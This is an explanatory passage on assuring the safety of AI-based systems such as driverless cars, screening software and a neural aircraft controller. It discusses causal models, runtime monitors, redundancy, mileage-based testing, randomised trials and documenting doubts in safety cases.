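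Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a script that changed the weather during the run. They present it as a proof of concept and do not measure whether the score would prevent collisions. Despite the word "causal" in the title, the network only calculates with observed conditions and never sets one. That is reasonable for a monitor, which judges the present situation, as long as it observes enough of it. In the earlier example, if a monitor observed only the camera's state, its confidence would rise when the lens got dirty; adding a rain sensor would prevent this.

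Some details are questionable. The network inherits the fault tree's assumption that the inputs to an AND gate are independent. The measure of completeness is the share of training samples that show relevant scenarios, so a training set containing only copies of one relevant scene would get the maximum score.

The researchers also refine the limits automatically by fitting a decision tree to simulated drives, but one of the resulting rules seems backwards. At high speed in heavy rain, the rule counts the car as within its operational design domain only when the fog value is at most 2,615. Their table of limits measures fog by visibility in metres, so the rule would allow driving in thicker fog but not in clearer air. The simulated drives may have used another scale, but if they didn't, the decision tree has probably picked up a pattern in that sample, much as a dirty camera looked safe in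 the logs, and an engineer who understands fog should overrule it.

### Missing causes and wrong arrows

All these calculations depend on the diagram. Ma and colleagues argue that better calibration cannot make up for a missing variable, an omitted relation or a wrong structure. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. If the weather is left out of the camera example, a model that predicts 2.4 events for a degraded camera and 2.8 for a clear one is perfectly calibrated. Collecting more logs will confirm both numbers, but the advice about the lens cleaner will still be wrong.

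Reversing an arrow in a causal model can do as much damage as omitting a variable. Suppose the table's "rain" and "dry" are replaced with "driving slowly" and "driving fast", and the cars slow down because their cameras are degraded. The logs could contain the same numbers, but speed is now a consequence of the camera's state. Setting the camera to "degraded" therefore also slows the car, and the correct answers are 2.4 and 2.8 after all. A lens cleaner would make the fleet slightly less safe, because the cars would drive faster. An analyst can't distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone, and has to know whether rain dirties the lens or the software slows the car when the lens is dirty.

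Gansch and colleagues would therefore have experts draw the arrows and take the probabilities from data, because people estimate them badly. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) illustrates the risk of letting an algorithm find the arrows. It concerns software agents that predict the results of each possible action and reject the unsafe ones. An earlier version of the work had reported 36 times fewer safety violations with a causal model than with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But in every run, the causal model had learned a diagram with no arrows. The test had only checked whether a model predicted that a variable set to a given value would have that value, and the Transformer had failed because the unsafe values lay outside its training range. The researchers could check the diagram because they had built the artificial worlds themselves, whereas nobody has the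 true diagram of a city street.

As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose making the model's limits visible and checking while the system runs whether its critical assumptions still hold. For example, a car could check whether its cameras degrade about as often as the model predicts for the current weather. Such a check can reveal that a documented assumption has failed, but it is much less useful for detecting a cause nobody thought of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes quantitative safety guarantees based on world models. It similarly argues that these models are useful for making designers' assumptions explicit, and warns that the assumptions may hold only part of the time.

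Experiments are better where engineers can run them. On a closed track, a tester could toss a coin before each run to decide whether to put a smeared filter over the lens. Randomizing this way removes every arrow into the camera's state, including arrows from causes that nobody has listed. The average difference in outcome between runs with and without the filter is the effect of the camera's state under track conditions. The tester still needs to know how those conditions differ from the street.

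### Keeping the model up to date

An engineer might accept all this and still refuse to build the model because of the work involved. Each table in a Bayesian network grows exponentially with the number of direct causes. A variable with five direct causes, each with three possible values, needs a table with 243 rows, and a sixth such cause raises that to 729. Wiesbrock considers such tables unmaintainable for a realistic set of operating conditions.

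Wiesbrock's solution is to have people state only how often each condition occurs overall and, in a simple formula, how one condition affects another. An algorithm then computes the complete network and recomputes it after every change. This saves a lot of typing, but the results depend on the formulas more than it may seem. In the camera example, half of the distance is rainy and half has a degraded camera. Both would also be true if rain had no effect on cameras, but the logs would then show 4 events against 2 and would not be misleading.

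Other proposals organise the work of building causal models or automate it. *CausalOps* (2023) describes an industrial life cycle in which a project manager defines the context, experts from several fields choose the variables, and experts or algorithms draw the arrows between them. Its worked example is a hypothetical driver assistance system. One option in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people could test by checking whether it gives enough credence to human-made models. This would make large models easier to build, but it would also bring back a learned component whose errors are hard to explain.

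One advantage of a causal model for maintenance is that it shows developers what to retest after a change. When they change a part of the system, they replace its equation in the model and add every variable downstream of it to the list for retesting. If Waymo had had a diagram with an arrow from the prediction software to the feature for priority vehicles, and another from that feature to whether a car waits at a school bus, the August 2025 release would have put school buses on the list. An analyst can make this list from the arrows alone, without probabilities. But the list will omit any effect whose arrow is missing, and it will be very long if nearly everything in the car depends on the predictions.

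### People and organisations in the equations

Equations describe cameras and brakes better than they describe people. Market pressure contributed to the crash in Tempe, but it is hard to say what setting market pressure to "low" would mean. The company could have a later deadline, fewer competitors or a different chief executive. Each could have a different effect, so a single variable called "pressure" has no definite equation.

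Modellers can partly avoid this by using decisions as variables. Uber could set the number of operators in each car to one or two, and Waymo can set the number of assistants on duty or the time after which an answer expires. Engineers can measure the effects of these decisions, and managers can act on the results.

People also adapt, which undermines the assumption that changing one equation in a causal model leaves the others unchanged. When engineers improve a machine, its supervisor may check it less carefully. A modeller can add an arrow from the machine's error rate to the supervisor's attention, but someone must then estimate the strength of that effect, which may differ between a new supervisor and one who has watched the same machine for months.

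Organisations also contain many feedback loops, such as the one between police patrols and the model trained on their arrests, but the diagrams in these methods do not allow a variable to cause itself. The usual solution is to give each variable a date, so that patrols in January affect the model in February, which affects patrols in March. In principle this works for any loop, but it adds another copy of the diagram for every month.

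When no equation is available, an analyst can still draw the arrow and calculate with a range. Suppose cars send a question about 1 stopped school bus in 100, and assistants wrongly release between 1% and 10% of those cars, depending on workload and training in unmeasured ways. The model then predicts between 1 and 10 illegal passes per 10,000 stopped buses from these errors, and better equations for rain and cameras will not narrow that range.

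## Safeguards and tests that need less causal knowledge

Waymo could reduce wrong answers at school buses without finding out why its assistants give them. It could require two assistants to agree before a car leaves a stopped bus, or keep its cars off the streets during the school run. It could also count the errors for a few months and decide whether the rate is tolerable. With safeguards and measurements like these, engineers need to know less about what happens inside a learned component but more about other things, such as how hard the car can brake, how its traffic will change next year, and whether two assistants tend to make the same mistake.

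### Restricting where the system works

The simplest safeguard is to keep the system out of difficult conditions. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW assured a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In its simplified example of such a system, the car must hand control back to the driver in rain, before roadworks and when the jam clears. In another example, a team calculates how often an automatic lane change may fail, decides that its sensors could not meet that limit, and drops the function without having to know what would make the sensors fail.

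Restricting a system to easy conditions can also raise the standard it has to meet. BMW's criterion is that an automated car must cause less harm than human drivers would. People also crash less in easy conditions, so a car that drives only in those conditions has to beat a lower human crash rate.

A list of permitted ranges can allow unintended combinations of conditions. For example, a list that permits speeds up to 60 km/h and temperatures down to −5 °C also permits 60 km/h at −5 °C, even if nobody has tested that combination. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that experts can often state the range of a single condition but find it almost impossible to define in advance how conditions such as weather affect each other.

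Christensen and colleagues therefore build the domain from recorded data. Each recorded situation gives a new one a score between 0 and 1, which falls as the two become less alike, and the method combines the scores:

total score = 1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × …

A situation that scores 0.5 against each of two recorded situations gets 0.75 in total, and it belongs to the domain if the total exceeds a threshold. This excludes untested combinations automatically. However, the method uses only the conditions that engineers recorded, so it cannot exclude low sun if they left out the angle of the sun.

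### A monitor that can overrule the component

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a component in operation and steps in when the component crosses a limit. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, planned one for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation with a piloted one. The monitor passes on every command that keeps the aircraft safe. When a command would not, the monitor replaces it with the safe command closest to what the network wanted:

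minimise ‖wanted command − actual command‖², subject to every safety limit

The limits must be set so that the monitor acts before the aircraft becomes unsafe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the aircraft must stay 60 metres from its leader, is closing at 20 metres per second, and can slow by 4 metres per second squared. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop closing, so the monitor has to act when the gap is still 110 metres. To write this rule, engineers must know how the aircraft slows down and have a reliable measurement of the distance, but they don't need to know how the network chose its command.

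Hobbs and colleagues planned other safeguards besides this monitor. The test aircraft would switch off the whole experiment if it left a small part of its normal flight range, and a safety pilot on board could take over at any time. The flights would take place by day, in clear weather and away from other traffic. The paper is a safety analysis from before the test, so it has no figures for how often the monitor would need to act or would fail.

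Engineers also have to check what happens after the monitor intervenes. An aircraft with open sky around it has somewhere safe to go, but a driverless car usually just stops. During San Francisco's blackout, driverless cars that had stopped to wait for human help got in the way of an ambulance.

### The case for layered checks

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that developers should base the safety argument on checks like these and trust the learned part as little as possible. They hold that very high confidence requires both tests and a thorough understanding of how a component works, and they consider that understanding infeasible for machine learning. Better training and internal restrictions help but don't justify a claim that failures will stay below some bound. A simpler component built by conventional methods can justify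 such a claim, so it should have final control.

A clear example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a defined volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the aircraft's position, and conventional guidance can turn it back. Safety then doesn't depend on understanding how the learned pilot works.

A car on a city street is much harder to safeguard, because the check also depends on detecting what is around the car. Software can easily calculate whether there is room to stop before a pedestrian, but if the learned detector missed the pedestrian, a check that relies on the detector's output will miss her too. Emergency braking based on an independent radar avoids this problem, but it brakes late and hard, sometimes unnecessarily, and covers only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat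 effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against sideways collisions at junctions.

One proposed solution comes from nuclear power. A plant's control system runs it efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. Engineers make their strongest safety claim only for the shutdown system, but the limitation system usually acts first, so the plant rarely needs an expensive shutdown.

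A car's main software might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency backup would detect an unknown obstruction and brake violently at the last moment. A second learned system, built only for safety, could treat the object as an obstruction earlier and change lanes. Nobody has to prove that this middle layer is reliable, because its job is to make the backup's violent braking rare enough for passengers and following traffic to tolerate.

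The argument is convincing wherever a simple check covers the hazard. Such a check would have helped in Tempe, where Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. That braking system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 later simulations. For city driving in general, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that developers would still have to justify their claims about how much the backup covers and whether people would accept its interventions. A conventional backup would also not have kept Waymo's cars waiting at school buses unless it could recognise a stop arm, which again requires perception.

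One suggestion is to use several specialised backups, such as one for dense traffic and another for motorways, with a detector that selects the right one. This would improve coverage, but the detector could also be wrong. Sometimes a developer can change the task instead, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track, where it hardly needs to recognise pedestrians.

### Two votes out of three

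Redundancy uses several components for the same job, so that one can fail without harm. In two-out-of-three voting, a car might brake when at least two of its camera, radar and lidar (laser distance-sensing) channels detect an obstacle. The car then still responds correctly if only one channel misses an obstacle or detects one that isn't there.

If each channel misses an obstacle with probability p, and the misses are independent, the vote fails when two or three channels miss:

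P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If three channels decide by majority vote and each fails independently once in 1,000 times, the vote fails about 3 times in a million. If 5% of each channel's failures instead have a cause that defeats all three, such as an object that stands still against a similar background, these shared failures occur with probability 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The remaining independent failures add 3 × 0.00095², or about 3 in a million. The total is about 53 in a million, roughly 18 times the figure for fully independent channels.

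Nearly all of the remaining risk now comes from the shared cause. If engineers removed every separate failure from all three channels, the total would fall only from 5.3 to 5 in 100,000. An engineer who doesn't know about the shared cause could spend years improving each sensor and hardly reduce the total risk.

For learned components, 5% may be optimistic. As Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, report, the errors of image classifiers remained correlated at close to 0.6 even when the networks differed in training data, design and starting weights. For two components that each fail with probability p, a correlation r gives:

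P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two networks each fail 1 time in 1,000 and the correlation between their failures is 0.6, both fail about 600 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. With this correlation, the second network would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors.

The experiments used small academic image sets, and some of those images may be hard for any classifier, so the figure of 0.6 may not apply to a car. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different simulated sensors worked better, but not well enough to give the full benefit of independence. This supports BMW's choice of physically different sensors over three networks that process the same camera image.

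Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that the three channels fail independently, although engineers can gain modest confidence that they do. To show that all three fail together less than one time in a million, a team would need about 3 million trials without a shared failure, which is the kind of testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

### How far to drive without a collision

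The most direct test treats the whole car as a closed box and counts collisions. Suppose a car has one collision every T kilometres on average, at a constant rate, and each collision is independent of the others. The probability that it drives d kilometres without one is e^(−d/T). Engineers choose d so that a car which only just misses the target would have a 5% chance of getting through:

e^(−d/T) = 0.05, so d = T × ln 20 ≈ 3T

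Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, give the same formula, which comes from ISO 21448. A target of 3.85 million km between collisions therefore needs about 11.5 million km without one. Rarer events need much more:

| Event | Average distance between events | Distance without one, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
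| Collision, example target | 3.85 million km | 11.5 million km |
| Accident with severe or fatal injuries, German motorways | 12.7 million km | 38 million km |
| Death, United States | 148 million km | 443 million km |

The German row uses figures for 2019 from *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022). The American row converts an estimate by the research organisation RAND, reproduced in *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019). RAND's estimate rises to 11 billion miles if the goal is to show that a car has 20% fewer deaths than human drivers.

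Developers would still need an impractical amount of data if they tested only the software that interprets images. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that a direct test of this software against human fatality rates would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost over €1 trillion. Several of their assumptions are rough, but even a hundredth of that cost, about €10 billion, would be more than most companies could afford.

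The test also rejects good cars. A car that is twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of driving 3T without a collision, and one that is ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A team can allow one collision, but it has to decide this beforehand, and the car must then drive about 4.7T, or 18 million km for the example target. If the team plans for no collisions and extends the test to 4.7T only after the car has one, the chance of passing a car that just misses the target rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

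### Software updates and changing conditions

A hundred test cars that each drive 300 km a day need more than a year to cover 11.5 million km. If the developer updates the software every two months, the cars drive only about 1.8 million km on each version. Adding up the distances for all versions assumes that no update affected safety, but Waymo's software release of August 2025 did.

As a partial solution, Betschinske and colleagues describe recording the sensor data once and replaying it through each new version. They accept this when only the software has changed, provided engineers have validated the replay. A new or repositioned camera requires new driving. Replay also can't show how other drivers would have responded if the new software had steered differently.

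Engineers can assess conventional software using what they know about its design as well as how it performs on the road. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known, the chance that it will run for another n is about even. If engineers who examined the design are 95% confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure. Engineers cannot examine a learned component in this way, so they have to drive much further to reach the same confidence.

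The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. A car that collides mostly on snow can meet the target in a mild winter and then miss it in a harsh one, without any change to the car.

Some developers want to reduce the distance they must drive in tests by driving mostly on routes where failures are common, then adjusting the result because those routes are overrepresented. Betschinske and colleagues warn that this becomes questionable if engineers have found only a correlation between the route and the failures. For example, a team might choose a tunnel because its cars often failed there, when the cause was a lens that was dirty that week. Once the lens is clean, the tunnel is an easy route, and the adjustment makes the car look safer than it is.

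### Near misses

Near misses are much more frequent than collisions, so a test could be shorter if engineers could calculate the collision rate from near misses. They can try this with extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with extreme events. They choose a measure of closeness, such as the time left before two vehicles would collide at their present speeds, fit a curve to the most extreme values and extend it to the point of collision. Suppose a car comes within 1 second of a collision 100 times in a million kilometres, and within half a second 10 times. If the count keeps falling tenfold with each half-second, the car will collide about once in a million kilometres.

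Betschinske and colleagues cite studies of ordinary driving in which such estimates agreed with accident statistics and needed far less driving distance than a test without collisions. But the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness, and there are no settled criteria for choosing a measure.

Other researchers use the sensors of automated cars to estimate how dangerous a street is. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes such work on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), which used data from Waymo's cars, checked its model against near misses that the researchers had held back. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. Overestimating severe events is safer than underestimating them, but the error still matters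 because engineers have to extrapolate from the severe end of the distribution.

The method also assumes that collisions have the same causes as near misses, since otherwise the curve cannot predict them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) objects that the relation between near-accidents and accidents probably does not hold in the difficult, rare cases. Most near misses may happen because a car detected another vehicle but braked slightly late. A car that does not recognise a pedestrian hits her at full speed, and its earlier near misses with other vehicles would not have revealed this failure.

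### BMW's test of the parts

BMW's framework aims to avoid impossible driving distances by designing the car so that engineers can test its parts. One example concerns a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The numbers are illustrative. The car meets this situation once in 50 hours, will certainly collide if it does not react, and kills someone in 1 of 10 such collisions. If the developers allow one death in a billion hours from this cause, the car may fail to react with a probability of at most:

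0.000000001 ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 0.0000005

Testing this directly would take about 2 million encounters without a failure. The design therefore uses the two-out-of-three vote among camera, radar and lidar, so each channel can be much less reliable than the combined system.

In another example, the three channels miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. The engineers estimate each failure rate as (failures + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), so that a channel with no observed failures does not get a rate of zero. This gives rates of about 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000, and the vote then fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the complete system as a closed box would have taken about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

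That saving depends on the channels failing independently. If 5% of a typical channel's failures were shared, they would add about 1 in 10,000 and make the result ten times worse. The framework treats shared failures as a central problem. BMW's engineers look for conditions that affect several parts at once, such as slippery roads that impair both steering and braking, and include them in a probabilistic model of the car and its surroundings. In the example design, the developers also train the channels on separate data.

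Planned experiments on a test track help find these conditions. One simulated example tests whether four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects the stopped vehicle: how far the vehicle sticks out, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. A team that changes one factor at a time finds no significant effect of the angle after 100 runs, while a team that tries all 16 combinations six times each finds a clear effect after 96. The first team misses the effect because, in the simulation, the angle matters only when the car is fast, and that team tested the angle only at low speed.

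This approach works without an explanation of the networks' internal numbers, but it requires a good deal of knowledge about everything else. Experts have to think of the angle before they can test it, and according to the framework, no known method can guarantee a complete list of hazardous scenarios. BMW used the framework to develop its traffic-jam system and get it approved, a level of practical use that most proposals in this field haven't reached. But the published figures are only examples, so outsiders can't check how much risk remained in the real car.

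The wider practice of testing chosen scenarios, often in simulation, has a similar gap. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) finds that researchers have mostly developed statistical methods for tests measured by distance driven, although companies increasingly test by scenario. Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed threshold for how many scenarios are enough. They conclude that none of the alternatives to driving on real roads can fully replace it.

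### The crash record of a driverless fleet

A large fleet in service eventually drives farther than any test can. Waymo's early report, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, all but 65,000 of them with a trained operator at the wheel. Where an operator had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would otherwise have done and included the predicted collisions. It compared the results with national statistics and found that its cars had avoided some common types of crash entirely, such as running off the road.

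At American rates, human drivers would cause about five reported injuries and less than a tenth of a death over 6.1 million miles, so the record was too short to show much about serious harm. Kusano and other Waymo researchers later compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries. This is much stronger evidence, because the miles are driverless and the benchmark is local. It does not extend to deaths, since average American driving would cause fewer than one death over that distance.

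The human benchmark is open to dispute. It comes from police reports, which miss many minor crashes by human drivers, while Waymo has to report its own. Researchers can only estimate a correction for this. Serious crashes are less likely to go unrecorded, so comparing them is fairer, but there are few of them. Human averages also include drunk drivers and old cars. A city that wants to know what robotaxis would replace may want to include them, while a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober professional driver may not. Another concern is that Waymo's own employees did the analysis, although they published enough detail for others to challenge it.

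A total over many months also mixes software versions, so it gives the fleet's average performance and cannot show that the latest release is as safe as earlier ones.

The most important limitation of a crash record is that it includes only crashes. The car that passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street hit nobody, and neither did the cars that blocked firefighters during the blackout. A fleet could halve the number of serious injuries and still have a defect that will one day kill a child at a bus stop. The crash record should carry a lot of weight in deciding whether to allow robotaxis at all, but it gives engineers almost no help in finding such a defect.

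### A trial of the whole arrangement

Crash records don't show whether the two groups of drivers faced the same conditions. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to the AI at random. The Swedish mammography trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each examination, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, software scored the examinations and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the examinations, and two read those with the highest scores.

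Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not cause more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results had shown that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

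The researchers did not need to know how the software recognised a tumour, or whether radiologists trusted it too much. The results already include any harm from radiologists following wrong advice, along with any benefit from the software. Random assignment also accounts for causes that nobody has listed, as the coin toss did on the test track. The trial is better evidence than any current causal model about whether these clinics should have used this arrangement.

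The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% could come from fewer cancers appearing later or from screening finding more, because the percentage is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers diagnosed before the next screening. For groups of equal size, the published figures imply that the AI group had about 29% more cancers found at screening but only 12% fewer afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may have been caught years early, which could save lives, while others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up is needed to tell.

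Rare outcomes are hard to compare even in a trial of this size. If 2 in 1,000 women in each group of 53,000 had developed a cancer between screenings, each group would have had about 106 cases, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of a dozen or more. The trial therefore can't establish that the 12% reduction was real.

The results also come from one arrangement. In a country where a single radiologist normally reads each examination, the software would replace less human work and would have to be compared with a single radiologist's reading. Another hospital may have other X-ray machines, younger patients or less experienced radiologists. The supplier may retrain the model. After several years, radiologists might also lose some of their skill at reading without help, as doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have done within months. A hospital can't judge which of these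 differences matter without knowing why the arrangement worked in Sweden, which the trial was not designed to explain. The hospital could instead run its own trial, if it has enough patients.

A randomised trial measuring deaths from driverless cars would be hard to run because it would need billions of miles, but a company could randomise smaller decisions. Waymo could install a new release in a randomly chosen half of its cars and compare how often the two halves illegally pass stopped school buses. If the fleet had 300 encounters with stopped school buses a day, split evenly between the halves, a defect that made cars drive on in 1 encounter in 100 would cause one or two illegal passes a day in the updated half. The company would probably notice within a week, before the other half received the defect, but only if it was already tracking these encounters.

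## Stating doubt inside the safety case

A company will count how often its cars encounter stopped school buses only if someone has suggested that a new release might change how the cars behave around them. Engineers often have suspicions like this that they cannot support with evidence. If a safety case covers only established causes, it leaves these suspicions out, and the people who decide on the release may never hear of them.

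### A worry nobody writes down

*Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes an imaginary safety meeting before a flight trial. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment can work in a certain flight profile. Nobody knows, because the design documents never gave its operating limits. The project managers had noticed the gap during design but did not think it needed attention afterwards. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too many tasks at once, but he keeps quiet because he isn't sure that this is dangerous.

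Leong and colleagues argue that meetings like this lose information because participants discard plausible but uncertain concerns. The team has limited time and concentrates on what it already knows. Some doubts can't be settled during the meeting because the tests haven't been run or the company hasn't hired the staff. If participants can only declare a hazard or move on, most will move on. Leong and colleagues propose recording the suspected link as uncertain and returning to it when more is known.

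To help teams think of such links, Leong and colleagues reviewed writing on more than 30 safety-related topics and compiled a checklist of over 200 entries in six families. The questions in the last column apply them to a driverless car at a school bus:

| Family of causal factor | Some entries on the checklist | A question for the school bus |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Distraction, fatigue, expertise | Do tired remote assistants give more wrong answers? |
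| Organisation | Incompatible goals, unrealistic time frames | Does pressure to keep traffic moving affect the answers? |
| Technology | Software, synchronisation | Can the signals change before an answer reaches the car? |
| Process | Training, overload, delay | Have assistants practised on school buses? |
| Information | Conflicting requirements, mistaken assumptions | Can two rules give the car opposite instructions? |
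| Environment | Weather, lighting, regulation | Does low sun hide the red lights? |

The analyst draws a hexagon for each person, machine or activity, with one corner per family, and an arrow for each suspected influence. An arrow from the "human" corner of an engineer to the "process" corner of a repair job might stand for a lack of expertise. If the team is sure the influence matters for safety, they add it directly to the hazard analysis. Otherwise, they log it and review it as new information arrives.

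One example concerns how an aircraft slows down after landing. Leong and colleagues suspect that ground crews may lack training for runway emergencies, but a team designing the aircraft would not know whether they do. The entry therefore stays open. The team can close it if the crews follow an international runway safety programme. If a later check shows that the crews' emergency procedure differs from the pilots', the entry becomes a potential hazard.

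The evaluation was thin, because Leong and colleagues applied the method to documents themselves and did not have working safety engineers try it. They compared ten kinds of diagram from a British defence framework with their six families and found that no single diagram covered all six, which is unsurprising because the diagrams are meant to be used together. In the aircraft example, they also identified the hazard of a wet runway keeping the sensors from detecting touchdown, but something very similar had happened to the Airbus at Warsaw 24 years earlier. They conclude only that the method plausibly improves hazard analysis.

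"Conflicting requirements" describes the defect behind Waymo's school bus recall well, but a list of 200 entries will contain a good description of almost anything. The number of links to consider also grows quickly with the size of the system. Five objects form 20 ordered pairs, and each pair allows 6 × 6 arrows, which makes 720 possible links. Leong and colleagues list the method's use on larger systems as an open concern. The log is the more valuable half of the proposal, because it takes little effort and would have kept both worries from the meeting on record.

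### One claim under challenge

Engineers can attach a doubt to the safety argument itself as a defeater, a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. This shows which part of the argument would fail if the doubt turned out to be right, which a log of suspected causes does not. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends that teams search for defeaters as systematically as they search for hazards, and keep the results in the safety case.

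A safety case can be set out as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

In a hypothetical safety case, a developer claims that a learned detector recognises a school bus's active signals in at least 99.9% of encounters in Austin. The developer supports the claim with a large test on recorded pictures, which the detector passed.

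A reviewer first objects that the developer ran the test on the previous release, which is an undercutting defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case, in which engineers had a tool for judging test results but had checked it only against an earlier version of a system. If the requirements have changed since, the old check provides no support for the changed parts. The developer can answer the reviewer's objection by repeating the test on the new release.

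Next the reviewer asks whether the detector would have passed even if the claim were false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend judging evidence by this question, and one of the measures they cite is:

support = (P(pass | claim true) − P(pass | claim false)) ÷ (P(pass | claim true) + P(pass | claim false))

Suppose a detector that meets the claim passes the test 90% of the time. If the pictures are easy and a detector that falls short passes 80% of the time, the support from a pass is (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.06. If the pictures include the difficult scenes and a detector that falls short passes only 10% of the time, the support is 0.8. The developer could report the same pass in both cases, but it is useful evidence only if the test included the difficult scenes.

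The developer now splits the claim into separate claims for daylight, dusk and rain, and tests each. Together, the three claims establish the original only if no other condition matters. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to state that assumption as a separate claim with its own evidence. The reviewer can then challenge it by asking about low sun. The developer can test in low sun or narrow the original claim to exclude it. If neither is possible yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported placeholder claim, "something missing here", which stays in the tree as a reminder.

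Finally, the reviewer produces a video of a car passing a school bus that has its signals on. The developer's records show that the detector recognised the signals, but a remote assistant then gave a wrong answer. The video is therefore a rebutting defeater for the broader claim, higher in the tree, that the cars wait for school buses, and the developer has to respond to it there. It does not rebut the claim about the detector.

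Under these rules, the case stays incomplete until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt (*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 2025). For example, the team might accept that it has never tested the detector on buses from a neighbouring state with different lights, since few of them come to Austin. Accepting a doubt does not improve the detector, but it lets a later investigator see that someone considered the problem and why they left it unresolved.

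The record is useful only if it is detailed enough. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that teams document defeaters poorly, which also makes it possible to game an audit by appearing rigorous. It derived 16 criteria for a standard card, which should state who raised the doubt and with what expertise, which version of the system it concerns, why the team accepted or dismissed it, what risk remains, and what would justify reopening it.

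The last item could have mattered for Waymo. A card on the conflict between waiting for a school bus and clearing the way could have listed any change to the prediction software as a reason for another review.

### What 40,000 tests are worth

Some researchers want to go further and calculate how much a doubt should lower a test result. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses a system called subjective logic to assess how confident engineers can be that a learned component meets its safety requirements. For example, a hypothetical component might need a recall of at least 98%, where recall is the share of objects present that it finds. In testing, it finds 39,800 objects and misses 200, so its measured recall is 99.5%. With so many tests, chance alone leaves a range of only about 99.4% to 99.6%.

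That range assumes that the labels are right and that the test pictures represent what the component will meet in use. Engineers can use subjective logic to include doubts about both. It divides the weight behind a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three add up to 1. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, give the formulas for r passes and s failures:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

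disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

The added 2 leaves some uncertainty after any finite test. Here belief is about 0.995, disbelief 0.005 and uncertainty almost zero. A degree of trust below 1 represents doubt about the evidence. Belief and disbelief are multiplied by this trust, and the amount they lose is added to uncertainty. The final estimate counts half of the uncertainty as success.

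The doubts about labels and representativeness lower the estimate from 99.5% to 98.76%. A trust of 99.5% in the labels and 99% in the choice of pictures, for instance, would have this effect:

combined trust = 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.985

belief ≈ 0.985 × 0.995 ≈ 0.980

uncertainty ≈ 1 − 0.985 = 0.015

estimate ≈ 0.980 + 0.015 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.988

The estimate drops only slightly, but the range around it becomes much wider, and its lower end is now about 96%, below the 98% target. The 40,000 tests then provide no more information than about 130 tests with perfect labels and perfectly representative pictures would. Ten times as many pictures would hardly change this, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from doubts about the labels and about how representative the pictures are. To meet the target, a developer has to check labels or study how the test pictures differ from conditions on the street.

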